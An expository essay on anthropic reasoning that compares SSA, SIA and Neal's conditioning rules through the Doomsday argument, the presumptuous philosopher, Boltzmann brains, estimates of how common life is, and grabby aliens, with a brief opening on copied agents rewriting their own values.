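An agent of the first kind has a reason to change itself if it expects to be copied. Suppose one copy will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, both copies are the agent's future selves, so it wants the chooser to choose the 2 units for the other copy. Afterwards, the chooser feels only its own pleasure and takes the 1 unit. The agent will therefore remove this kind of selfishness beforehand if it can rewrite itself. The third design has a similar problem, because its values change with each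 observation and the earlier agent would want to prevent that.

The second design is stable, but it doesn't fit human beings, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One reply was that a pointer would be enough. A goal could refer to "the person here", much as a memory address refers to whatever a computer has stored there. But copying the agent would also copy the pointer, and each copy's pointer would pick out a different person, so the copies would again disagree about who should get the pleasure.

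One simple explanation of why people are selfish anyway is that each person's brain is connected only to her own nervous system, so she feels her own pain directly and has to infer everyone else's. Another commenter suggested that infants learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, because they only partly share the emotions they see. Wei Dai accepts that the first explanation may be true, but it describes an agent of the first, unstable kind. Natural selection didn't favor stability in such agents, because our ancestors couldn't expect to be copied and couldn't rewrite their own values.

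An agent that could do so might not want to bind itself to a fixed plan, because its later self may know more or calculate better. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that such an agent should instead make itself updateless and drop its indexical values, leaving its later self free to work out the details. If many agents did this, most agents in the universe might eventually descend from them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, compares selfishness towards copies to the inconsistent impatience that makes people abandon their plans when a temptation is close. Both may describe human psychology accurately, but she thinks a rational agent would resolve either conflict by negotiation.

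It is less clear what a person should do with her selfish values. Wei Dai points out that an AI of the third kind would freeze its current values, since that is the best way to serve them. A person might think that her values had gone wrong as they narrowed, and want to rewind them. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. He doesn't conclude which is right. Giving up selfishness wouldn't settle the price of Beauty's coupon either. An agent that cares about all its copies still has to choose whether to add or average their gains, and the copying example can't show which is right, because the number of copies in it is the same whatever the agent does.

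In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a theory that would leave less to preference. Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions and judge policies by their worst-case expected value. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes both the physical world and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation determines which computations the world runs. An agent finds itself wherever its own program runs, so its behaviour when it has copies is well defined. But the theory also implies a monotonicity principle, which *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* explains. The agent must act as if no event had negative value, so it could not treat the creation of suffering people as bad in itself. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* offers new definitions that remove this requirement. In a 2023 reply to Wei Dai, Kosoy had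 already acknowledged that dropping the requirement might turn anthropic questions back into questions of preference.

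## The Doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher

The two astronomers want to know which theory of the universe is true, and the choice of anthropic rule can greatly affect their answer because the number of observers may differ between their theories by a factor of thousands or trillions. SSA then leads to the Doomsday argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. SIA leads to near-certainty that the universe is crowded, which Bostrom illustrates with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. In both cases, Armstrong's decision theory determines only which bets to take, and those depend on whom the agent cares about.

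### A birth rank near 100 billion

Suppose humanity will either die out after 2×10¹¹ births in total or spread through the galaxy and reach 2×10¹⁴. From what you know about asteroids, wars and space travel, you give each possibility a credence of 1/2. You also know that about 10¹¹ people were born before you.

Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you are equally likely to have any place in the order of births. If the total is *n*, the probability of having your particular rank is 1/*n*. The odds for early extinction are therefore

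½ × 1/(2×10¹¹) : ½ × 1/(2×10¹⁴) = 1,000 : 1,

and your credence in it rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If you had started at only 1 per cent, you would end at about 91.

The philosopher John Leslie, who credits the argument to the physicist Brandon Carter, accepts this conclusion. Most others do not, but they disagree about where the mistake is. Bostrom (2008) wrote in *The doomsday argument* that no one had found a simple or trivial flaw in the argument, although he says in his *Anthropic Preprint Archive* that he thinks it is not valid.

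SIA removes the shift. It multiplies the prior probability *P*(*n*) of each total by *n*, because a larger total gives you more chances to exist. The probability of your rank then divides by *n* again:

*P*(*n*) × *n* × 1/*n* = *P*(*n*).

Each of the two totals again has probability 1/2, and your birth rank rules out only totals smaller than itself. The physicist Ken Olum defends this answer in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, building on work by the philosopher Dennis Dieks. Olum argues that we should treat people who might have existed the same as people who do. On this view, you were more likely to exist if humanity is long-lived, and this exactly offsets the lower chance of being born so early.

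Schwarz describes a variant that makes the SSA answer look worse. A device will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. Under SSA, your early birth rank makes you almost certain that the digit is even, though birth ranks seem to have nothing to do with the constant. Under SIA, your probability that it is even stays at one half.

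Neal points out that the argument works with any group of known size that you know you belong to, so you don't need to know your exact birth rank. For example, about a billion people were born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first visit to the moon. The probability that a random human belongs to this group is 10⁹/*n*, so a member who knew nothing else about history would also get odds of 1,000 to 1 for the smaller total.

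But a person who knew only that she was human would not know her birth rank. Under SSA she would stay at even odds, while under SIA she would favour the larger total by 1,000 to 1 with nothing to offset it. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject SIA. Bradley Monton tried to construct a Doomsday argument that works without knowledge of birth rank, which would have supplied the missing offset. *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (Bradley, 2005) argues that Monton's attempt fails.

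### A trillion to one before the experiment

In Bostrom's example, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, but one universe contains 10²⁴ observers and the other 10³⁶. The physical evidence favours neither, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother. She has multiplied each prior by the number of observers and obtained odds of

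½ × 10³⁶ : ½ × 10²⁴ = 10¹² : 1

for the larger universe.

If the physicists ran the experiment anyway and the result favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, she would still favour the larger by a million to one. As Neal says, the chance that fraud, incompetence or bad luck produced the result is surely greater than one in a trillion, so virtually no experiment could persuade her.

Her odds also depend on how common her situation is, because SIA counts only observers who share her evidence. Armstrong notes that if each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, she would have no reason to favour either. The example therefore requires that people with her evidence be a trillion times as numerous in the larger universe.

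That assumption fails if she learns her location and that location exists only once under each theory. She then returns to even odds under SIA, while under SSA a philosopher who had been at even odds becomes nearly certain that the universe is the smaller one.

| What the philosopher knows | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her location | even odds | 10¹² to 1 for the larger universe |
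| A location found once in each universe | 10¹² to 1 for the smaller universe | even odds |

The Doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher are both versions of the numbered-rooms case with larger numbers. The presumptuous philosopher is like a person who hasn't looked at the number on her door, and someone who knows her birth rank is like a person who has looked and seen a 1.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström uses the symmetry to defend SIA against Bostrom's objection. In *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), he imagines that humans know they are alone in the universe and have removed every risk of early extinction. They will survive until the world ends, which happens after 10²⁴ observers on one theory and after 10³⁶ on the other. The philosopher who accepts SSA now tells the physicists not to bother, because she is a trillion to one sure of the shorter future.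 Neither philosopher would adjust the physicists' odds in the other's case. Häggström concludes that the two cases together favour neither rule, and suspects that any theory will have some consequence as bad as these.

A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed avoiding both problems by updating on anthropic evidence only when SSA and SIA agree. This works badly in the numbered rooms, because the two rules disagree both before and after you look at your door. You would stay at 1/2 throughout, even though finding a 1 has to lower your credence in tails.

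### Who belongs in the reference class

The Doomsday figure of 1,000 to 1 depends on taking the reference class to be all humans and nobody else. Neal asks whether it should include extinct species of the genus *Homo*, or the other great apes if experiments showed them to be cleverer than we think. It is also unclear whether our descendants would still count if they had computers implanted in their brains. People might colonise the galaxy only after such a change. If so, and if the class excludes anyone who has undergone it, the number in the class is about the same whether or not humanity survives, and the argument does not change the probability of extinction.

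Adding observers who exist in either case also weakens it. Suppose the class includes 10¹⁴ aliens whose numbers don't depend on what happens to us. The odds for early extinction are then

(2×10¹⁴ + 10¹⁴) : (2×10¹¹ + 10¹⁴),

or about 3 to 1. With 10¹⁷ aliens, they are almost even. But if you think that all intelligent species tend to share the same fate, either dying young or spreading through their galaxies, the full 1,000 to 1 returns. It now favours the hypothesis that most species die young.

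Neal also objects that the argument makes our chances of colonising the galaxy depend on discoveries that should be irrelevant to them. Suppose archaeologists found that an extra 10¹¹ people had lived in ancient China. Your birth rank would rise by that amount, and so would the smallest total number of humans you could consider possible. If you were comparing two totals, and the smaller rose from 10¹¹ to 2×10¹¹ while the larger stayed at 10¹⁴, the odds against colonising the galaxy would fall from 1,000 to 1 to 500 to 1, roughly doubling our chances.

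SSA can also lead to absurd resistance to evidence about the past. The blog post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* gives the example of archaeologists who find overwhelming evidence that quintillions of Neanderthals once lived. If Neanderthals are in the reference class, SSA makes it very improbable that you would be one of the few who aren't Neanderthals, so you should reject the finding. Neal has a similar case about a village of a hundred people who know only that theirs is the highest in the world. Under SSA, the odds they assign to a world population of a few million rather than a few billion should be a thousand times higher than their visitors' reports alone would support.

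Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, claim that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question being asked. They make this claim for full indexical conditioning, which adds a sampling step to Neal's rule. Their argument is informal so far, and they leave a full theory of reference classes to later work, so anyone using SSA today still has to decide whether to include the aliens in the reference class.

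### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, constructs cases in which SSA seems to give people power over chance events. Adam and Eve know that they are the first two humans, and that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from them. Adam wants a deer for dinner without hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer soon limps past their cave.

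Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in a million. If it comes, there will only ever be two humans, and Adam was certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't come and there will be two billion humans, his chance of being one of the first two was one in a billion. With all humans in the reference class, his odds for the deer are

1/1,000,000 × 1 : 999,999/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,

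or about 1,000 to 1. He can sit back and wait. In another version, the event that decides whether they have a child has already happened, so their resolution seems to affect the past.

Quantum Joe is the only observer who has existed so far. He builds a quantum device that has a one in ten chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him if it produces any other digit. Under SSA, he should be 99.9 per cent sure of a zero, because he would be a very atypical observer if the clones were going to exist. This conflicts with the Principal Principle, which holds that a person who knows the chance of an event, and has no special information about how it turned out, should use that chance as her credence. SIA leaves Adam and Joe with the ordinary chances, because whatever happens, only one person is in Adam's position and only one is in Joe's.

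Bostrom describes these consequences as *prima facie*, and Adam doesn't have to think that his resolution causes the deer to come. But it would be bad enough if he could rightly expect the deer to come. In his book's chapter *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom directs the cases against SSA with a universal reference class, and he goes on to look for a version with a narrower one. If Adam may leave his descendants out of the class, the deer is as unlikely to come as ever, and the Doomsday argument fails for the same reason.

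Narrower reference classes lead to another problem. Neal shows that two friends who have pooled all their evidence will generally still disagree about which theory is true if each uses a class that excludes the other. They can avoid this only by using a class that includes them both.

SIA has a milder version of Adam's problem. Suppose a woman has a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. She arranges to fall asleep before the draw and wake in a sealed room, in a trillion copies if the ticket wins and as one person if it loses. Under SIA, anyone who wakes should think the odds are a million to one that she won. But before she falls asleep, her credence in winning is still one in a million, so she has no reason to expect the arrangement to help. Beauty's credence changes in the same way between Sunday and Monday, but by less.

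### Ever larger worlds

SIA has no limit on how strongly it can favour a theory. Anyone can propose that the universe has hidden regions containing enormous numbers of people in your exact situation, and can raise the number faster than you lower your credence in the proposal. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises benefits so large that even a tiny chance of them seems to outweigh everything else.

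*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that SIA's preference for more observers favours a universe crowded with civilisations, but searches have found no sign of any. Supporters of SIA therefore need something that limits the number of civilisations. The paper treats this as indirect support for its model, in which a destructive "infection" can spread through the cosmos.

If an infinite universe is possible and would contain infinitely many people in your situation, SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite, however small your initial credence. But it then gives you no way to work out which kind of infinite universe you are in. Carlsmith imagines that God presses a button once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and that each press creates infinitely many copies of you. Two infinite sets of copies are no more numerous than one, so the thirder's reason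 for favouring tails disappears. Many cosmologists take seriously models of the early universe that imply an infinite universe, so the difficulty also arises in cosmology.

Armstrong points out that SIA can fail even if you are sure the universe is finite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of 2 observers, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by its number of observers, which gives a weight of 1 every time. These weights add up to infinity, so you can't rescale them into probabilities that sum to 1. The same problem arises whenever the expected number of observers is infinite.

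Infinity is a problem for SSA too. On any theory with an infinite future, a person who knows her place in the order of births is a finite part of an infinite reference class, so *n*/*r* is zero and she would have to be certain that the theory was false.

Carlsmith takes some comfort that expected utility theory and population ethics break down in ways similar to SIA, and people still use them. The comparison helps SIA less than it might, because someone who worries about Pascal's mugging can cap how much she values any outcome, while SIA has no similar cap on how much weight the number of observers can have.

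### Accepting the trillion to one

Carlsmith argues that SIA is better than SSA, though he dislikes several of its results. He suggests that the presumptuous philosopher may be a "good bullet", meaning an unwelcome conclusion that we should accept because avoiding it commits us to worse ones. He compares this to a dispute in population ethics. On the simple view that a population is better the more total welfare it contains, a vast number of barely good lives would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Philosophers have proposed many theories to avoid this "repugnant conclusion", and Carlsmith thinks some of them imply things that are harder to believe.

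He also argues that the philosopher's odds follow from premises that are hard to deny. She reasons like a thirder in Sleeping Beauty, and Dorr and Arntzenius's argument for 1/3 applies to her too. Suppose that 10³⁶ people wake in the dark on both theories. After a few minutes, on the theory with the smaller population, a voice tells all but 10²⁴ of them that they are extras. On the other theory, the voice never speaks. Before then, SSA and SIA both give even odds. If you hear nothing, both give odds of 10¹² to 1 for the theory with the larger population, because silence was certain on that theory and had a one in a trillion chance on the other.

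Bostrom's case differs from this one only in that the extras never exist, instead of existing for a few minutes and then finding out what they are. Someone who rejects the philosopher's conclusion has to say that this difference changes the odds by a factor of a trillion. A halfer can reply, as she did about Beauty's sleep, that nobody could have observed their own non-existence.

*SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* offers a more direct defence. A particular possible jar is more likely to be made if a factory makes a million jars than if it makes ten. Likewise, you are more likely to exist under a theory on which there are more people. Your existence is therefore evidence for that theory, by the same rule as any other evidence. On this view, the philosopher's conclusion seems strange only because people aren't used to considering that they might not have existed.

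It is hard to say what the probability of your existing was. We can describe a particular jar before the factory makes it, but it isn't clear who "you" were before you existed. One commenter on the post objects that SIA would require people to be drawn at random from a stock of immaterial souls. Neither SIA nor SSA has to assume that a draw took place, but without one, defenders of SIA need another reason to treat your existence like a successful draw.

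Jesse Clifton makes a related objection in a reply to Carlsmith. Suppose you draw one ball from an urn that is equally likely to contain ten balls or a hundred. Drawing a ball doesn't favour the larger urn by ten to one, because you would have drawn one in either case. Clifton prefers SSA with the smallest possible reference class, which contains only observers with exactly your evidence. This avoids both the Doomsday argument and the philosopher's odds, but it leaves your credence at 1/2 in the green room, where a wider class gives 9/10. Clifton accepts this counterintuitive result.

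Bayes' rule can't be used to decide between these views, because they differ about what the evidence is and how probable it was. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) similarly argues that when an approach treats an observer's location as random, the kind of random selection it assumes determines the answer.

### Conditioning on all your memories

Neal's rule, FNC, gives the Bayesian defence a definite meaning by replacing "I exist" with the statement that someone with exactly your memories exists. Any theory of the universe gives that statement a probability, with no assumptions needed about souls or reference classes.

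Neal illustrates the rule with a psychology experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, all numbers being equally likely. Each subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you conditioned only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, you would think 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one. If you also condition on everything else you remember, including your age, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, these details identify you without the word "I", and the ratio becomes 20 to 1. You would get the same ratio by reasoning that you were 20 times as likely to be recruited for the larger experiment.

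FNC gives no shift in the Doomsday case. Your memories include your approximate birth rank. Whether humanity ends at 2×10¹¹ births or at 2×10¹⁴, someone with that rank exists and is equally likely to have the rest of your memories. People born later can't add to the probability that someone has your memories, because they would remember a later date.

In the presumptuous philosopher's case, FNC gives much the same answer as SIA. If each of *N* observers has a tiny chance *ε* of having your memories, the probability that at least one of them does is

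1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*,

which is very close to *Nε* as long as *Nε* is small. Neal estimates that a human brain could hold about 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, so *Nε* is negligible even with 10³⁶ observers. The larger universe is again favoured by a trillion to one. Brewer and colleagues reject FNC partly because they think it leads to inappropriate conclusions of this kind about life in the universe.

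Neal's response depends on why one theory has more observers than the other. If the theories agree on the size of the universe but differ on how densely observers occur in it, he thinks the preference for more observers is right. His example is a theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik that planets like Earth form only in a narrow band of the galaxy. Suppose the band contains 1/20 of the galaxy's stars, and you start with even odds between this theory and one on which such planets form everywhere. Under FNC or SIA, your existence on a planet makes the odds 20 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, and learning that the sun lies in the band returns them to even. Under SSA, with planet-dwellers as the reference class, your existence leaves the odds even, and learning the sun's location makes them 20 to 1 in favour of his theory.

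To decide who is right, Neal imagines a dozen intelligent beings living in the atmosphere of every star, including ours. They exist on both theories, so they can treat us as ordinary evidence. Finding people on a planet of their star shifts their odds from even to 20 to 1 against Marochnik, because they had only a 1 in 20 chance of living in his band. Learning that the star is in the band brings the odds back to even. They are like someone who finds a certain fish in an acidic lake and wants to know whether it lives only in acidic lakes. She has to look in another lake to learn more.

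The star-beings therefore agree with FNC at both stages. A supporter of SSA can make them agree with her by putting star-beings and planet-dwellers in the same reference class. But then they must favour Marochnik by 20 to 1 before they have looked at anything, since his theory has fewer planet-dwellers and so makes it less surprising to be a star-being. This is the same reasoning as in the Doomsday argument, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who accepts that argument.

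If the theories differ in the size of the universe, Neal can find no companions whose evidence would support the preference for more observers. He grants that a trillion to one seems unreasonable here, but he questions the even prior odds behind that figure. Suppose one theory says space is a torus, the other says it is a sphere, and the torus has a trillion times the volume. Evolution has given us some feeling for how fish behave, but none for the shape of space, so we have no good reason to start at even odds or any others. Supporters of the smaller universe could also add a trillion more such universes to their theory, and FNC would then favour neither side. Olum has suggested giving each theory a prior inversely proportional to the size of its universe, which would cancel the effect exactly, but Neal finds this contrived. Neal's doubts make the philosopher's confidence seem less justified,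 but they also leave a follower of FNC with no usable odds between such theories.

### Freak observers

Unlike SIA, FNC limits how much a universe's size can count in its favour. The probability that someone has your memories can't exceed 1, so once a universe is large enough to make such a person almost certain, extra size makes practically no difference. FNC therefore favours an infinite universe over a small one by a very large but finite factor.

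In an infinite universe where conditions vary at random, someone with your memories, including a reading of 2.7 kelvin for the background radiation, exists whether the true temperature is 2.7 or 3.1. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), your reading is therefore not evidence for either temperature. In a smaller universe it is evidence, because a person with all your other memories is unlikely to exist twice and is much more likely to have read 2.7 if that is the true temperature.

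This is why some form of self-sampling, which Bostrom used to make such readings count as evidence, seems unavoidable to many people. Neal advises ignoring the problem of infinity for now, "which is certainly what everyone does in everyday life." He doubts that what we should believe about our own neighbourhood could depend on whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably vast. He may be right, but he offers this advice as an interim measure, and cosmologists can't follow it when they test models of an infinite universe.

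Self-sampling gives the wrong kind of answer if most observers like you are brains formed by chance. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who proposed that the ordered universe we see might be a chance fluctuation. On some models, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so by simple counting you are almost certainly one of them. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) describes how Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo developed this problem for modern cosmology.

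But if you were, your memories of physics would be false, and you would have no reason to believe the model. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability and takes it as a reason to reject such models. The 2024 paper also discusses an argument that believing you are a Boltzmann brain defeats itself, which might reassure us that we are ordinary observers, but it notes that models with too many Boltzmann brains would still be unstable in Carroll's sense.

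*Realism about the external world* (2026), a collaboration between authors who disagree, includes the view that counting brains is the wrong way to approach the question. On this view, you are a "self state", roughly the information that makes up your present experience and memory. An ordinary observer's brain and a Boltzmann brain can both represent the same self state, so there is no fact about which of them you are. The useful question is what you will experience next, which might be an ordinary day on Earth or everything around you dissolving into hot radiation.

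*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) answers that question with a universal prior, which gives more weight to patterns that a shorter computer program can produce. An observer who uses such a prior expects an ordinary day even if she knows that her universe is full of Boltzmann brains. The paper also argues that without some such bias towards simplicity, she would have to conclude that she was probably a Boltzmann brain even in a universe that contained none. On this view, the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model. This reply won't persuade someone who rejects the prior because she thinks her expectations should follow the number of brains in each situation.

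In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam argues that no way of assigning credences to purely self-locating possibilities is rationally compelling, and warns against using SSA to support strong claims about reality. She makes an exception for everyday cases that only appear to be about self-location, such as a driver who treats herself as a random sample of the people on a motorway to predict how fast each lane will move. Her view would remove support for the Doomsday argument and for the claim that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. It would also make it harder to explain how a thermometer reading can be evidence in a universe where every reading occurs.

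## Estimating how common life is

Astronomers know of only one inhabited planet, so they have to use self-locating evidence to estimate how common life is. Life began on Earth within about half a billion years of the planet's formation. The Sun is a G-type star with a lifetime of about 10 billion years, but about three-quarters of all stars are M dwarfs. These are small and dim, and some will last for trillions of years. Astronomers have also found no sign of other intelligent life.

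### Adding a draw to Neal's rule

Brewer and colleagues analyse this evidence with full indexical conditioning (FIC). FIC keeps FNC's condition that someone with exactly your memories exists, and adds that you are that person, out of everyone in the reference class. The likelihood of a hypothesis, meaning the probability it gives to your evidence, is therefore

P(someone with your exact data exists) × P(you are that one among all observers, given that they exist).

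In their example, Alice has spent her life in a cell. She knows that she was born in Wales and that the USA exists, but not how many people live in either. If there are *W* Welsh people and each has a tiny chance *ε* of matching Alice in every detail, the probability that she exists is about *Wε*. If she does exist and there are *U* Americans, the probability of being her is 1/(*W* + *U*). The product is proportional to *W*/(*W* + *U*), the Welsh share of the combined population.

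Suppose Alice began by treating every value of Wales's share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so her credence that Wales was the larger country was 1/2. Multiplying by the likelihood and normalizing gives a share *f* the density 2*f*, which raises that credence to 3/4. The total population doesn't appear in the likelihood, so she learns nothing about it unless her prior linked it to the share. Her conclusion about Wales is wrong, but most people who reason this way will be American and will reach the right answer.

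SSA gives the same result if the reference class is everyone in the two countries. Under SIA and FNC, the likelihood is proportional to *W*, the share multiplied by the total. If Alice's priors for the share and the total are independent, she still gets 3/4, but she also expects a larger total population than she did before.

### What our existence shows

That difference matters more when we estimate how common observers are. Suppose there are *N* habitable planets, each with a probability *θ* of producing life, and that life, where it arises, has a probability *φ* of leading to observers. Brewer and colleagues give *θ* and *φ* log-uniform priors, which spread credence evenly over powers of ten. Under FNC, the likelihood is proportional to *θφ*. Alice should then be 99.9 per cent sure, without leaving her cell, that life arises on more than one habitable planet in a thousand. SIA gives the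 same answer.

Under FIC, the number of observers cancels and leaves a likelihood proportional to

1 − (1 − *θφ*)^*N*,

the probability that there is at least one observer anywhere. With a million planets, this is almost 1 whether *θφ* is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. It falls to about 1/1,000 if *θφ* is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence only against hypotheses on which there would probably be nobody at all. SSA agrees, as long as it discards universes without observers.

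*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (Baxter 2026) uses similar reasoning to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If a single history of the universe would probably have been lifeless, the existence of life favours theories on which many histories are real. Under FIC, that support stops growing once a theory makes it almost certain that at least one observer exists.

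### Life's early start

Lineweaver and Davis concluded in 2002 that life's early start on Earth is strong evidence that life begins easily. Brewer argued in 2008 that their result came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured it.

In the new paper's model, life begins at random on each of *N* planets at an unknown rate *λ* per billion years, during a window of *T* billion years. Every planet with life has the same number of observers. On Alice's planet, life began after 0.5 billion years and the planet is now 4.5 billion years old. The FIC likelihood is proportional to

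(1 − e^(−*NλT*)) × *λ*e^(−0.5*λ*) / (1 − e^(−*λT*)).

The expression in brackets at the front is the probability that life begins anywhere. The fraction is the probability density of a start at 0.5 billion years on a planet where life begins within the window. If *T* is 10 (the Sun's lifetime in billions of years), this fraction peaks at about 0.74 when *λ* is 2 and levels off at 0.10 as *λ* approaches zero. An early start therefore favours easy life over very rare life by at most about 7 to 1. If the prior for *λ* is log-uniform over many powers of ten, as Brewer's was in 2008, a factor of this size leaves very rare life a serious possibility.

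Under FNC, the likelihood is proportional to *λ*e^(−0.5*λ*), which does not level off as *λ* approaches zero. FNC therefore favours a rate of 2 over a rate of one in a million by more than 700,000 to 1, as does SIA. SSA with all observers as the reference class gives the same 7 to 1 as FIC.

Most of the gap comes from the number of living planets, not from when life began on ours. If Alice takes as given that her planet has life by now, the likelihood of the date alone is the fraction above with *T* set to 4.5. The date then favours easy life by at most about 3 to 1, whichever anthropic rule she uses.

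Life's early start on Earth may not be evidence that life arises easily. If intelligence usually takes about 4 billion years to evolve, observers on a planet of Earth's age will nearly always find that life began early, however rare life is. With *T* set to 1, the fraction who find an early start is 0.85 for a rate of 2 and almost 1 for a very low rate, so an early start no longer favours a high rate. Baxter cites a 2012 analysis by Spiegel and Turner that also found an early start compatible with a low rate.

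### Why the Sun isn't a red dwarf

Rocky planets at temperatures suitable for life are common around red dwarfs. In *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, Kipping (2021) asks why, then, we don't orbit one. In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), he also asks why we live in the first 0.1 per cent or so of the roughly 10 trillion years in which stars will shine.

His model has two unknowns. One is the smallest mass a star can have and still host observers, with a uniform prior from 0.08 to 1 times the mass of the Sun. The other is how long a planet can produce observers, with a log-uniform prior from the age of the Earth to 10 trillion years. He simulates a million stars and treats every eligible star as equally likely to be ours. The evidence favours a minimum mass over luck as the explanation for our position by about 1,600 to 1. A limit on the planet's lifetime could explain why we are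 early, but not why our star is yellow, and the evidence favours a minimum mass over this limit alone by about 33 to 1. If planets produce observers for at most 10 billion years, the minimum mass is above 0.34 solar masses with 95 per cent confidence, which rules out about two-thirds of stars as hosts.

Brewer and colleagues use a simpler model in which the likelihood is the share of all observers who live around G-type stars. If red dwarfs hosted 99 per cent of observers, the likelihood would be 1/100, against 1/2 if the two kinds of star hosted equal numbers and 1 if red dwarfs hosted none. Our living around a G-type star is therefore strong evidence against a large red-dwarf majority, but it barely helps us distinguish between equal numbers and no red-dwarf observers at all. These shares count individuals, so a high share for G-type stars might only mean that their civilisations are more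 populous. The current date is evidence about when observers around G-type stars tend to live, but not about red dwarfs unless the priors connect the two. Most red-dwarf life could still lie in the distant future.

SSA supports both calculations. Under SIA and FNC, the evidence depends on what stays the same across the hypotheses. In Kipping's model, lowering the minimum mass adds observers around red dwarfs without changing how many live around stars like the Sun today. The number of people in our situation is then the same under every hypothesis, so the 1,600 to 1 ratio disappears. If the total number of observers were independent of the red-dwarf share, as in Alice's prior for Wales and the USA, SIA would agree with FIC about the share. Kipping's assumption is more natural here, since making red dwarfs sterile wouldn't add observers around stars like the Sun.

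Kipping anticipates this objection and grants that a prior favouring universes with more observers could overwhelm his result, but he calls such priors dogmatic because almost no data could change them. He recommends reporting only the factor of 1,600, which he says everyone can agree on. But the factor depends on treating us as a random draw from all observers, which a supporter of SIA rejects. SIA is also not dogmatic in this case. Once its supporter takes the Sun's type into account, her odds on red-dwarf life return to their original value, and she can update normally on telescope observations of whether red dwarfs' planets have atmospheres.

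### How large a reference class is large enough?

Brewer and colleagues use Alice's case to defend their claim that any large enough reference class leads to the same conclusions. Suppose she counts herself among everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood becomes Wales's share of that larger population, which is Wales's share of the UK multiplied by the UK's share of the total, so it is still proportional to Wales's share of the UK. If her priors for the two shares are independent, she learns the same about Wales as she would if her reference class were the UK alone.

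This informal argument fails when the priors are linked, as in the case of the coin that creates one person or ten. In that case, FIC gives the same credences in tails as SSA, which are 1/2 if the class excludes the ten engineers and 11/13 if it includes them, even though both classes contain everyone whose number is in question. The paper's appendix gives a correction for linked priors, but the correction depends on which class Alice chose.

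The result about our existence also depends on the choice of reference class. The number of observers cancels only because the class consists of observers. Brewer and colleagues say that a reference class need have no connection with consciousness, so suppose it also includes a vast number of rocks that exist however rare life is. The probability of being Alice, given that she exists, is then practically the same on every hypothesis, so the likelihood is again proportional to the number of observers, which is the FNC answer they wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that a class containing only Alice also turns FIC into FNC. Their moderate conclusion therefore requires a class between these extremes, and saying that it must be "large enough" doesn't specify which one.

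### Grabby aliens

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* rises as *t*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. If long-lived planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should therefore appear long after ours.

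Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history by supposing that some civilisations are "grabby": they expand quickly and stop others from arising in the space they occupy. New civilisations then have to appear before the universe fills up. Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a sample from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. On that basis, they estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

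This is an SSA argument, because it favours hypotheses on which our date is typical. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook runs one model under several anthropic theories, using three priors for how easily civilisations arise. His evidence includes our date, the habitable lifetime of the Earth and the absence of visible grabby civilisations. The table gives the credence that we are alone in the observable universe. For ADT, which has no anthropic credences, it gives the weight an agent should put on that possibility when making decisions.

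| | Life easy | Middle prior | Life hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, members of civilisations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, adding welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, averaging welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

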